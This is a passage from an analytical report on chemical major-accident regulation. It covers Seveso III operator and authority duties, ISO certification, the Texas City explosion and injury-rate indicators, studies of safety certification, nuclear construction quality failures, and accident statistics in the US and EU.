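The operator (the company that runs the site) first notifies the authority. IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) lists what a notification contained under the 1996 directive, and Seveso III requires much the same: the substances, their quantity and physical form, the activity, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make it worse. The operator of a new site must send this a reasonable time before construction or operation starts. If an accident at one site could set off another at a neighbouring site, the operators must also exchange information and account for the combined hazard in their plans.

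Every operator must then write a major-accident prevention policy, a short document that sets out the operator's aims and principles for controlling major hazards. The policy must cover management's role and commit the company to continuous improvement and a high level of protection. Mitchison and Porter place it at the top of a hierarchy of documents that get more detailed at each level, down to working instructions. The operator must review the policy at least every five years.

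#### The seven items of Annex III

The safety management system puts the policy into practice. Annex III requires it to be proportionate to the hazards and the organisation's complexity, and to cover seven items, most of which resemble OSHA's elements. The table's last column draws on Mitchison and Porter's advice to operators and on signs of a working system that inspectors described to Hailwood and colleagues.

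| Item | What the procedures must cover | Sign that they work |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and personnel | Roles at every level, training, and the involvement of employees and contractors | In interviews, staff understand the written procedures and follow them |
| Identification and evaluation of major hazards | A systematic search for hazards in normal and abnormal operation, with their likelihood and severity | The results determine training, maintenance and emergency plans |
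| Operational control | Safe operation, maintenance, alarms, temporary stoppages, and ageing or corroded equipment | Instructions contain current operating limits and also cover start-up and emergencies |
| Management of change | Modifications, and the design of new installations | Temporary changes end on time and do not become permanent by default |
| Planning for emergencies | Identifying foreseeable emergencies, testing and reviewing the plans, and training everyone who works on the site | The scenarios come from the site's own hazard analysis |
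| Monitoring performance | Progress towards the policy's objectives, and the investigation of accidents and near misses | Staff check safety-critical equipment before anything fails |
| Audit and review | Periodic assessment of the system, and a documented review by senior managers | Auditors are independent of the unit they audit, and managers act on the findings |

Management of change is broader in the guidance than in OSHA's standard. Mitchison and Porter include changes in people, software and external circumstances. If a plant cuts its night shift from four operators to three, it should check whether three people can shut it down safely while one of them is calling the fire brigade, even though its equipment is unchanged.

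Audits and reviews also have different purposes. An audit checks whether people follow the system, while in a review senior managers consider whether the system is suitable and possibly whether its objectives are right. A plant could pass every audit of its tank inspections and still need a review because it inspects the tanks too rarely.

Upper-tier operators must have a full Annex III system. A lower-tier operator may use other suitable means, as long as these take account of the same principles and are proportionate to the hazard. Some countries are stricter. In Germany, every site under the national major-accident ordinance needs a safety management system, according to *Darstellung des Sicherheitsmanagementsystems im Sicherheitsbericht*, guidance from LANUV, the environment agency of North Rhine-Westphalia. The chlorine and ammonia site would therefore need a safety management system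 in Germany.

#### The safety report

An upper-tier operator has to write a safety report. In it, the operator must demonstrate that:

- the prevention policy and the safety management system are in effect
- it has identified the major hazards and possible accident scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures
- the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the site are safe and reliable enough
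- it has an internal emergency plan, and has given the authority the information for an external one

The report must also give the authority enough information to decide on new developments nearby. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it.

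The word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on the operator. If an operator with a large chlorine store writes only that it "regularly maintains all hoses", the authority can't tell whether the hazard is under control. A convincing report would estimate how often a hose might come loose, state how quickly a valve would stop the flow, and specify which department tests the valve and how often.

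Authorities have found it difficult to decide when a demonstration is good enough. Hailwood and colleagues summarise a 2010 workshop in Germany with 33 participants from inspection authorities in 21 countries. They describe widespread uncertainty about this question, and about how to document weaknesses in a management system well enough to support enforcement. Safety reports did not always clearly connect the accident risks with the measures meant to control them. Like OSHA's standard, the directive sets no numerical limit for tolerable risk against which authorities could judge a demonstration.

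The inspectors' list of features of an effective system includes leaders who give safety "equal priority" when it conflicts with other corporate aims. This is weaker than the IAEA's rule that safety comes first.

### What the authorities must do

Many of the duties in Seveso III fall on public authorities because a company can't carry them out alone. A chlorine company, for example, can write an emergency plan for its own staff, but it has no power to close a motorway or evacuate a school.

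The operator of an upper-tier site writes the internal emergency plan, and the authority writes the external one. The authority may waive the external plan if the safety report supports this, for example because no accident would have effects outside the site. According to the European Commission, 96% of upper-tier sites had an external plan or an exemption in 2019–2022. Authorities are supposed to review and test the plans at least every three years, but in 2022, 21% of existing plans had not been tested in that time. Governments mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, and some mentioned a lack of staff or money.

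Member states must use land-use planning to maintain appropriate distances between Seveso sites and places such as homes, public buildings and major roads. They have to consider these distances when they approve a new site, a modification or a development nearby. Suppose a site has 20 homes within reach of its worst release, and the council then allows 180 more in the same area. The chance of a release is the same, but ten times as many homes are now at risk. The company's management system can't prevent the new homes from being built, because the company doesn't own the land.

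**Information to the public.** Anyone must be able to find out what a site does, which dangerous substances it holds and when officials last inspected it. For upper-tier sites, the public must also have access to a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. People who could be affected by an accident must regularly receive instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Residents of Seveso had no such instructions in 1976. The Commission found that authorities made these instructions actively available for 96% of upper-tier sites in 2022, up from 91% in the previous reporting period.

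The standard interval between inspections is one year for upper-tier sites and three years for lower-tier sites. An authority may choose other intervals if it has systematically appraised the sites' hazards. In 2019–2022 authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and used appraisals to set the programme for the rest. They inspected 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65%. The lower annual figure for upper-tier sites may be acceptable, since a good appraisal lets inspectors spend more time where the danger is greatest, but several countries also said that the pandemic had reduced their visits.

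An authority must prohibit the operation of a site if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient, for instance because the operator has seriously failed to take action called for in an inspection report. Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states did this at 67 sites, or 0.6% of all Seveso sites. It isn't clear from the Commission's figures whether the other 18 had no sites this deficient or were reluctant to prohibit their operation.

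### ISO certificates at Seveso sites

Many Seveso operators are already certified to ISO 14001 or ISO 45001, or registered under EMAS, the EU's environmental management scheme. EMAS includes the requirements of ISO 14001 and adds a public environmental statement checked by an outside verifier. Official guidance lets operators build on these systems but doesn't treat certification as proof that they meet Annex III.

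Annex III describes the safety management system as including part of the company's "general management system", so it does not require a separate organisation with its own manuals. Mitchison and Porter accept that an operator may extend a system it already has for quality, health or the environment. The operator must then ensure, and demonstrate where necessary, that the extended system fully covers major accidents and meets the directive's requirements. Their guidelines do not name any ISO certificate as sufficient to show this.

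A German guidance form from LANUK (2019), as the North Rhine-Westphalian agency is now called, lists the requirements of Annex III. Next to each requirement, the operator enters the chapter of its management handbook, the internal procedure or the other document that deals with it. A company with a well-organised ISO handbook can fill in much of the form quickly, and both the company and the inspector can see from any empty rows what is missing.

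A full row isn't enough either, because the chapter it cites may cover the subject but not the hazard. Suppose the chlorine and ammonia site is in Germany and is certified to both ISO 14001 and ISO 45001. In the row on emergencies, the company enters chapter 8 of its handbook, which contains plans for a warehouse fire and a small acid spill, along with records of yearly drills. The inspector asks what happens if a chlorine hose comes loose while a tanker is unloading and the wind is blowing towards the primary school 400 metres away. Chapter 8 doesn't cover this, so the company has to add the scenario, decide who closes which valve, and agree with the fire brigade on who warns the school. It can do this within the existing handbook, and the drills and records it already has will be useful.

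The table applies the same test to each scheme, judging by what the scheme covers.

| Scheme | What it can help to show | What the operator still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | The company controls its documents, audits itself and prepares for environmental emergencies | The system covers a sudden large release as well as routine emissions and waste |
| ISO 45001 | The company trains and consults workers, and investigates incidents | The hazard analysis includes rare events and people outside the fence |
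| EMAS | As for ISO 14001, and an outside verifier has checked the public statement | As for ISO 14001, with a safety report if the site is upper-tier |

There are good reasons to let companies combine the systems. A report from Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, cites research showing that quality assurance rules can be transferred to safety in chemical plants. Brocal (2018) treats ISO 45001 as a possible complement to the EU directives on workplace safety and major accidents. These sources support using one structure for several purposes, but neither shows that a certified company has analysed its major hazards well.

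Inspectors have found that certificates can make their work harder. Hailwood and colleagues report that large companies may hold several certificates for quality, occupational safety and environmental management, and that it is often difficult to see how these companies deal with major accidents. For example, a shared training procedure may cover forklift driving, waste sorting and chlorine unloading in the same paragraph. This evidence comes from inspectors' experience, reported at one workshop, and not from a comparison of certified and uncertified sites, so it does not show that certified sites are less safe.

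Authorities also have their own methods of assessing a management system. The EU's inspection guidance, by Papadakis and Porter, arranges its suggested questions by the items of Annex III. Birgit Richter's *Auflistung der Fragen mit Bewertungshilfen zur Unterstützung der Beurteilung von Sicherheitsmanagementsystemen* (2017), compiled for North Rhine-Westphalia, contains 135 pages of questions with advice on judging the answers. Such lists help make inspections consistent, but Hailwood and colleagues note that much inspection had concentrated on whether procedures and responsibilities existed, which an ISO auditor can also check. A Seveso inspector can add most by judging whether the measures are adequate, which takes a technical understanding of the chemical process.

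Certification does not automatically reduce how often a site is inspected either. When an authority appraises sites to set its inspection programme, it must consider at least their potential impact on health and the environment and their record of compliance with the directive. A country could add certification to these factors, but the directive doesn't require it. By contrast, the EU's directive on industrial emissions includes participation in EMAS among the factors that determine how often officials visit a plant.

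### Evaluation and changes in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission published its second report on Seveso III on 19 September 2025 and concluded that countries were implementing the directive well overall. The report's summary, *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), lists remaining problems with inspections, the testing of external emergency plans and public information. The Commission intends to investigate countries with persistent problems in emergency planning and public information, and may start legal proceedings. Six cases were already open against member states that had not correctly written the directive into national law.

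The report relies mainly on the governments' own returns, some of which contained mistakes or counted the same inspections twice. It also measures activity more than quality. It shows how many sites were inspected, but not how many of those had a weak hazard analysis or poor management of change. An authority that spends two hours checking documents at each site could therefore report the same inspection rate as one that spends three days with the operators.

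In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) decided to change the format of these returns from 1 January 2027. Countries will first use the new format to report on 2023–2026. It is simpler and puts more emphasis on numerical and standardised data. This will make countries easier to compare, although the quality of a management system is hard to express as a number. The decision does not change operators' duties.

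The Commission also sees new sources of danger, including floods and storms that damage chemical sites, hostile attacks, and the storage of hydrogen and batteries. Its main response so far has been to share knowledge and experience among authorities and experts. On the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso release in July 2026, it acknowledged that risks persist and promised to keep the framework "fit for purpose", according to AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*. No amendment to the directive appears to have followed.

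## Does a good general safety record indicate a low risk of catastrophe?

Many safety managers believe that a company that prevents everyday injuries is also likely to prevent disasters, because both depend on disciplined staff and on managers who correct faults promptly. If they are right, a low injury rate or an ISO 45001 certificate is useful evidence that a chemical plant is unlikely to have a disaster, and inspectors could spend less time on its relief valves. The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-known case against this belief.

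### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates chemical accidents, found that liquid flowed into a distillation tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it stayed closed. The liquid is normally about 6.5 feet (2 metres) deep. By 1 p.m. it had reached 158 feet (48 metres), but the control room instrument had been showing less than nine feet and falling. Its calibration came from data sheets that were probably 30 years out of date. One high-level alarm had sounded early that morning, but a second malfunctioned.

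About twenty minutes later the tower overflowed through its emergency relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges. The drum's stack opened straight into the air. About 7,600 gallons (29,000 litres) of flammable liquid shot out of it in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near work trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. A flare, which burns such discharges safely, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, but cost had discouraged managers from installing one.

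### How BP interpreted its injury rates

At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety management at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion. Bowman (2007), one of the panel's 11 members, summarised its findings for Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*.

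Before the accident, BP measured process safety mainly by injury rates. Those rates had improved significantly, and BP took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel concluded that this had created a "false sense of confidence". The Board's investigators likewise found that executives relied too much on injury statistics. Managers tried to improve safety between 2002 and 2005, but they worked largely on slips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety got worse.

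Texas City's safety record looked good only by its injury rate. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 workers had died there. In 2004 alone the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other accidents that killed three people. A new manager had described the equipment in 2002 as "in complete decline", and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed a death there within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. BP's managers therefore had much better evidence than the injury rate, but gave that evidence too little weight. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA also relied on injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, because its national programme concentrated on sites where those rates were high.

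BP also had many management systems. The panel found internal engineering standards, regular audits, a relatively effective system for preventing personal injuries, and active programmes for analysing process hazards at all five refineries. But the auditors mainly checked that the systems required by law existed, and BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were making the refineries safer. The same findings recurred from one audit to the next. As reports moved up the company, staff combined the figures from different refineries, so senior managers could no longer see which refinery had problems.

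The Texas City accident is good evidence against relying on injury rates, but only indirect evidence about certification, because neither Bowman nor the Board's announcement of its findings mentions an ISO certificate there. The audits are relevant to certification because a certification auditor also mainly checks whether the required parts of a system are present and in use.

Some of the causes were failures of ordinary management, which a general standard is supposed to prevent. After BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999, the refinery went from two control room operators for the area to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but managers never acted on it. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

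The refinery had failed to follow many of the requirements in OSHA's process safety standard, but the standard also does not require a management of change review for cuts in staff or budgets. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended adding this requirement, and its 2025 review of the accident, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, still rated OSHA's response as unacceptable. ISO 45001's short clause on planned changes does include changes to the workforce and the organisation of work, so here the general standard covers something that the hazard-specific one leaves out.

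### What ten years without a disaster can show

BP could have looked at its record of major accidents instead of injuries, but that record is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe unless it is bad. Suppose a plant's yearly chance of catastrophe is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and an inspector thinks the two are equally likely. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise the inspector's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 52% (0.999^10 / (0.999^10 + 0.99^10)), and twenty years should raise it to only 55%.

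Each further clean year adds very little evidence. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the safer plant, the inspector would need about 330 clean years. A company with 33 plants could collect that much experience in a decade if they all had the same risk. But the Baker Panel found that BP's five refineries had quite different safety cultures.

Smaller releases are much more informative if they have the same causes as large ones. Suppose each plant has 100 small releases for every catastrophe. The safer plant would then average one small release in ten years, and the more dangerous plant would average ten. The table shows how likely each plant is to produce three possible records over a decade.

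| Record over ten years | Safer plant (1 in 1,000 a year) | More dangerous plant (1 in 100 a year) | How far the record shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 99.0% | 90.4% | 1.1 to 1 towards the safer plant |
| At least one catastrophe | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 to 1 towards the more dangerous plant |
| Three small releases or fewer | 98% | 1% | About 95 to 1 towards the safer plant |

The Board's investigators found this kind of evidence at Texas City, where flammable vapour had escaped from the same blowdown drum eight times before. The refinery had investigated only three of those releases. No real plant has a fixed ratio of small releases to large ones, and a company that stops reporting small releases will appear to become safer. Still, counting releases can reveal a risk within a few years that would take centuries to detect by counting disasters.

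Injuries happen often enough to count, but the counts help in judging the risk of an explosion only if injuries and explosions share causes. When a worker slips on a wet staircase, investigators learn something about the staircase and perhaps about the site's discipline, but nothing about whether a level instrument is calibrated correctly.

### Injury rates and chemical accidents at 1,086 sites

To test whether injuries and major accidents are connected, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, combined the injury rates that companies reported to OSHA with the chemical accidents they reported to EPA between 1996 and 2000. The disasters at Texas City and at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, had led people to doubt the connection. The Longford explosion, in 1998, killed two workers at a site with an otherwise excellent safety record. Andrew Hopkins,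 a sociologist who studied it, argued that companies attend to what they measure at the expense of what they don't, so a focus on lost-time injuries can make them complacent about major hazards. Elliott and colleagues think such complacency may well have been present at both sites. But they point out that little factual analysis supported either this view or the opposite one, that excellence in one kind of safety brings excellence in the other.

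They could match records for 1,086 sites, which averaged 3.4 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. Of these sites, 53 had an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage, people told to shelter indoors, or at least $100,000 in property damage. Those 53 sites had injury rates 24% lower than the other sites.

Differences between industries could explain this. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and much larger hazards. The researchers therefore adjusted for each site's hazard, measured by how many dangerous chemicals it held and how far each exceeded its threshold quantity. They then found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either accidents that injured someone or accidents with the more serious consequences listed above.

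The study found weak evidence that sites with more than ten injuries per 100 workers had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but the pattern could have been due to chance. If it is real, a very bad injury record is a warning sign, even though a good one offers little reassurance. The study could also have missed a moderate link because it covered only 53 sites. Most of the accidents were also far smaller than the one at Texas City. The study is better evidence that a low injury rate doesn't prove process safety than that the two are unrelated.

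Elliott and colleagues suggest a financial reason why the two might diverge. When injuries fall, managers see lower workers' compensation costs within a year or two, but the savings from preventing an explosion never appear in the accounts.

### What studies of certified companies measured

Certification seems to reduce injuries. The most relevant study, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), examined OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. It combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. According to BSI, the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

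The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total injury and illness cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

A customer choosing between suppliers benefits from both parts of this result, since a certified workplace is safer on average whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification can count only on the second part, and perhaps not all of it, because the companies in the study had volunteered. BSI, which sells certification, goes well beyond the injury data when it says the research "conclusively" proved benefits for an organisation's growth and development as a whole.

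In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (2014), Lo, Pagell and colleagues studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety improved after certification, as did sales growth, productivity and profitability. The gains were larger in companies with more complex operations and tighter coupling, where a problem in one step passes quickly to the next. Refineries and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so the finding gives some support to using general standards there. But disasters are too rare for a study of 211 companies to detect a change in how often they happen.

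The evidence for ISO 9001 is weaker on safety, as one would expect of a quality standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

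None of these studies measured major accidents. Their results could support a claim about catastrophes only if injuries were linked to chemical accidents, and Elliott and colleagues did not find that link.

#### Responsible Care

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of Responsible Care, an environmental, health and safety programme that the American chemical industry's trade association has required its members to follow since 1988. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, before members needed outside certification. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

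Member plants had more accidents than other plants, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1. Larger companies with more hazardous plants may be more likely to join, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many accidents the same plants would have had without the programme. They concluded that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A simpler method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

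The direction of the effect may well be right, but the larger estimate is hard to believe. In the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model predicts that if member plants had never joined, they would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.7 accidents that involved process safety or breaches related to the programme's codes. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger.

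In 2005 the association began requiring certification by outside auditors, which made a before-and-after comparison possible. Members could certify either a system built on the plan-do-check-act cycle or a version combined with ISO 14001. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 sites between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

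That result does not rule out a useful effect, because the data included too few accidents to reveal one. Even in a 2014 version of the study with more than twice as many observations, Li and colleagues had only 150 accidents over 16 years. At the members' average rate, their sites would have had about 21 accidents in the six years after 2005. If certification had prevented a fifth of them, the same proportion as for injuries under OHSAS 18001, there would have been about four fewer, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Li and colleagues also suggest that the programme may have achieved most of its safety gains in its early years, which would leave less for certification to add.

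Even these studies do not separate catastrophes like Texas City from other serious accidents. In both, a single fatal fall counts as an accident, and so does an explosion that kills 15 people. They show that researchers can measure, though not very precisely, how management programmes affect serious accidents, but the effect on the rarest and worst accidents remains unmeasured.

### Indicators for process safety

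After Texas City, both the Baker Panel and the Board recommended that companies measure process safety separately from injuries, using both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as fires and releases. Leading indicators track the condition of safeguards before anything goes wrong, for example by counting the pressure vessels that are overdue for inspection.

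The Center for Chemical Process Safety published a guide to such measures in December 2007. In April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute followed with a standard, RP 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the first two tiers as suitable for nationwide public reporting and the other two as meant for use within a site. The examples in the table apply the tiers to events and faults at Texas City.

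| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The explosion of March 2005 | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An earlier vapour release from the blowdown drum, if it was small enough | Public reporting |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems and breaches of safe limits | Liquid rising far above its normal level during a start-up | Within the site |
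| 4 | How well the management system is working | Recommendations from hazard reviews that nobody has carried out | Within the site |

The third tier would have been particularly useful at Texas City. Abnormally high liquid levels and pressures had occurred in almost every start-up of the unit since 2000, but BP investigated none of them. Anyone who counted the abnormal start-ups would have seen the problem years before the explosion, even while the injury rate was falling.

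BP has since adopted such indicators, including fires and explosions, flammable gas releases, and overdue inspections and tests. The third edition of RP 754, published in 2021, requires companies to weight events by severity and extends the system to chemical sites outside the petroleum industry. The Board presents the standard as an improvement but does not compare accident rates before and after companies adopted it.

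Better indicators can still fail if managers don't act on them. BP had tracked some process safety measures before 2005, but according to Bowman, it apparently did not understand or accept what they showed about the risk of a major accident. Staff can also make an indicator look better without making the plant safer. Public reporting gives a company a reason to classify a release as minor, and the panel thought BP's system probably already led to underreporting of incidents and near misses.

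Leading indicators have the same weakness. The refinery's maintenance software let staff close a work order even if nobody had done the repair. Before the fatal start-up, supervisors knew that the tower's level instrument had problems but signed off equipment checks that nobody had done. A chart of completed checks would have shown no problem that morning, and only someone who tested the instrument would have found the fault.

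## Do hazard-specific rules prevent major accidents?

Injury rates and certificates are poor guides to the risk of a catastrophe, but that doesn't mean hazard-specific rules reduce the risk. Defenders of these rules mostly base their case on how equipment fails and on companies' lack of reasons to look for rare dangers. Evidence on whether the rules work is harder to find, and some of the most detailed comes from nuclear construction sites where work went badly wrong despite strict rules.

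### Quality failures at plants built under Appendix B

By the early 1980s, five American nuclear projects were notorious for quality problems: Marble Hill, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon. Builders had made parts incorrectly at some plants, while at others the owner could not show whether the parts were right. The NRC halted safety-related work at Zimmer because the quality assurance system was deficient. The owners then decided to convert the plant to coal, apparently because proving that the completed work was sound would have cost too much.

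Congress ordered the NRC to find out why this had happened under Appendix B. The staff's report, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984), usually cited as NUREG-1055, draws on case studies of six projects: Marble Hill, South Texas, Diablo Canyon and three that had avoided major quality problems. The staff used a consultant's review of management at Zimmer and had time for only a partial study of Midland. They looked at matters such as how well managers understood the work and whether bad news reached the top of the company, instead of auditing records.

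Altman and colleagues concluded that the root cause was that some utilities' managers failed or were unable to run a management system that controlled the whole project. Poor craftsmanship played a part, but they considered it an effect of bad management. Welders can't do good work if the drawings keep changing or the right materials haven't arrived. More prescriptive engineering criteria would not have lessened the problems at any of the five plants.

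This gives considerable support to advocates of general management systems. The troubled projects were weak in planning, purchasing, contractor oversight and senior management involvement, all of which ISO 9001 covers. Altman and colleagues describe the 18 criteria of Appendix B as a management control system that utilities should have used to run construction as a whole. They report a suggestion to rename the criteria so that company boards would stop leaving them to the quality department.

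But the same cases show the limits of general competence. Marble Hill, South Texas and Zimmer were their owners' first nuclear plants. One first-time owner had built about twenty fossil-fuelled plants, all on time and within budget, and it approached the reactor in the same way, with fixed-price contracts, familiar contractors and few of its own staff on site. A chief executive had called his company's first planned nuclear plant "just another tea kettle". A certification auditor might well have approved of these companies because their earlier projects had gone well, but they lacked knowledge of nuclear construction. Palo Verde was one of the more successful projects, whose owner was also inexperienced but hired key people who had done the work before.

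A voluntary standard also seems unlikely to have rescued the troubled projects, because their owners already had a legal duty to run a quality system. The NRC could refuse them an operating licence if they didn't.

The study's investigators knew which projects had failed before they interviewed anyone, so they may have found bad management partly because they expected it. The three better projects are a useful check on this, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of bad management from that of inexperience or the many changes in regulation at the time. Midland went wrong even though its owner already had two operating reactors and an experienced builder. Altman and colleagues also did not try to measure how much the faults affected safety, or how effective quality assurance programmes were. The study is good evidence that Appendix B can fail when managers don't use it, but it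 can't show how many faults the rules prevented at other plants.

### Accident counts in the United States and Europe

Companies covered by EPA's Risk Management Program reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026). In these comments, former regulators oppose EPA's plan to remove most of the 2024 amendments. The 45% fall is too large to be luck, because a yearly count of about 147 typically varies by only about 12 (√147) if accidents happen independently.

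The cause of the fall is much less clear. The programme applied to every covered site throughout the period, so there is no group of similar plants without it for comparison. Companies may also have closed old plants, automated dangerous jobs or kept smaller stocks for reasons unrelated to the rules. EPA argues that the decline shows companies had successful prevention programmes before 2024. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, replies that EPA has no data linking the decline to those programmes. Ruch is right about this, but there is also no data linking the decline to the original rules.

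The decline also can't be used to judge the 2024 amendments, because the figures end in 2023. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a summary of the group's objections, reports that 335 of the accidents in those ten years had effects outside the site.

PEER's own count rose from 83 accidents in 2021 to 131 in 2025, based on reports to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other count, which covers different years. The Board also deals with releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage whether or not EPA's programme covers the site, so accidents could have become rarer at covered sites and more common elsewhere. Part of the rise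 may also come from companies learning that they had to report, since the Board's published reports go back only to April 2020.

In its response to petitions against its 2019 rule changes, EPA (2020) summarised critics' charge that it had used outdated data and undercounted accidents, making the decline look larger than it was. Even an accurate count would mostly measure accidents much smaller than a catastrophe. BlueGreen Alliance (2021), which campaigns for stricter rules, cites EPA figures of more than 1,500 accidents and 58 deaths, or about one death for every 26 accidents.

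The EU's record is even harder to interpret. Under Seveso III, governments report an accident to the European Commission if it meets certain criteria, such as a death or at least €2 million of damage on the site. These criteria differ from the American ones, so comparing the totals would not show which system works better. Too few accidents qualify to reveal a moderate improvement. Suppose the EU's 11,059 sites have 30 such accidents a year, and a reform prevents a tenth of them. There would be about 300 accidents in the ten years before the reform and about 270 in the ten years after it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Other changes at chemical sites over those twenty years could also affect the count.

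### A better comparison, but for pollution

Researchers can test a rule more fairly when some places adopt it and others don't. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based regulation of toxic chemicals, much like the Massachusetts planning law. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at other plants. Total releases of toxic chemicals fell more at the regulated plants, which were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

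Unlike the accident counts, this design removes the effect of trends that were the same everywhere, such as new technology. It doesn't remove the effect of other differences between states. A state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or more demanding voters, and its plants might have improved faster anyway. Federal law also changed during this period. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also uses the dates when states adopted their programmes, found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on releases.

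Another problem is that companies report their own releases. Closer monitoring could lead them to report more, for fear of being caught, or less, to avoid attention. According to the same study, which of these happens depends on how well regulators can check the reports.

Bennear's result is still the best evidence that a legal duty to plan can change what companies do. It is weaker evidence that such a duty prevents explosions, because companies can measure emissions more easily than explosion risk, and cutting emissions often saves them money. The result is probably still somewhat relevant to accidents, because a plant that uses less of a toxic chemical usually has less of it to spill.

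### AB Specialty and the limits of a list

On 3 May 2019, an explosion killed four workers at AB Specialty Silicones in Waukegan, Illinois. The Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021) reports that workers were mixing a waterproofing product in a tank with a loose lid when an operator pumped in potassium hydroxide solution, which was not an ingredient. The solution is alkaline, and one of the ingredients, XL 10, releases hydrogen when it meets an alkaline solution. The company kept XL 10 and potassium hydroxide solution in blue 55-gallon drums that looked nearly identical once the caps were off.

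The mixture foamed over, and hydrogen escaped into the building. The workers saw the foam but couldn't see or smell the gas, and no hydrogen detector was in use. The company had tried out two gas detectors in another part of the building, but both had failed by March, which staff blamed on silicone in the air. The ventilation system may have made the explosion worse by mixing the hydrogen with air.

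OSHA's process safety standard and EPA's programme did not apply because neither listed the chemicals involved. OSHA had chosen the reactive chemicals on its list using instability ratings that the National Fire Protection Association had designed for emergency crews. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself or with water, but many dangerous reactions occur between two substances that are fairly harmless apart.

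The Board had already studied 167 reactive accidents from 1980 to 2001. Only about 10% involved chemicals with the two highest ratings, the ones OSHA had used. Adding the next two ratings would still have covered fewer than half of the chemicals involved. From 2002 to 2019 the Board investigated six more reactive accidents in which neither agency's rules covered the chemicals, including AB Specialty. The six accidents killed 11 people in total.

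One of the six, at MGPI Processing in 2016, shows that the rules can miss a hazard even when the chemical is listed. During a delivery, sulphuric acid went into a tank of sodium hypochlorite (bleach), and the two produced a cloud containing chlorine. More than 140 local residents sought medical attention. Chlorine is on both agencies' lists, but it did not bring the plant under the rules because the plant did not store it. It formed only when the two liquids mixed.

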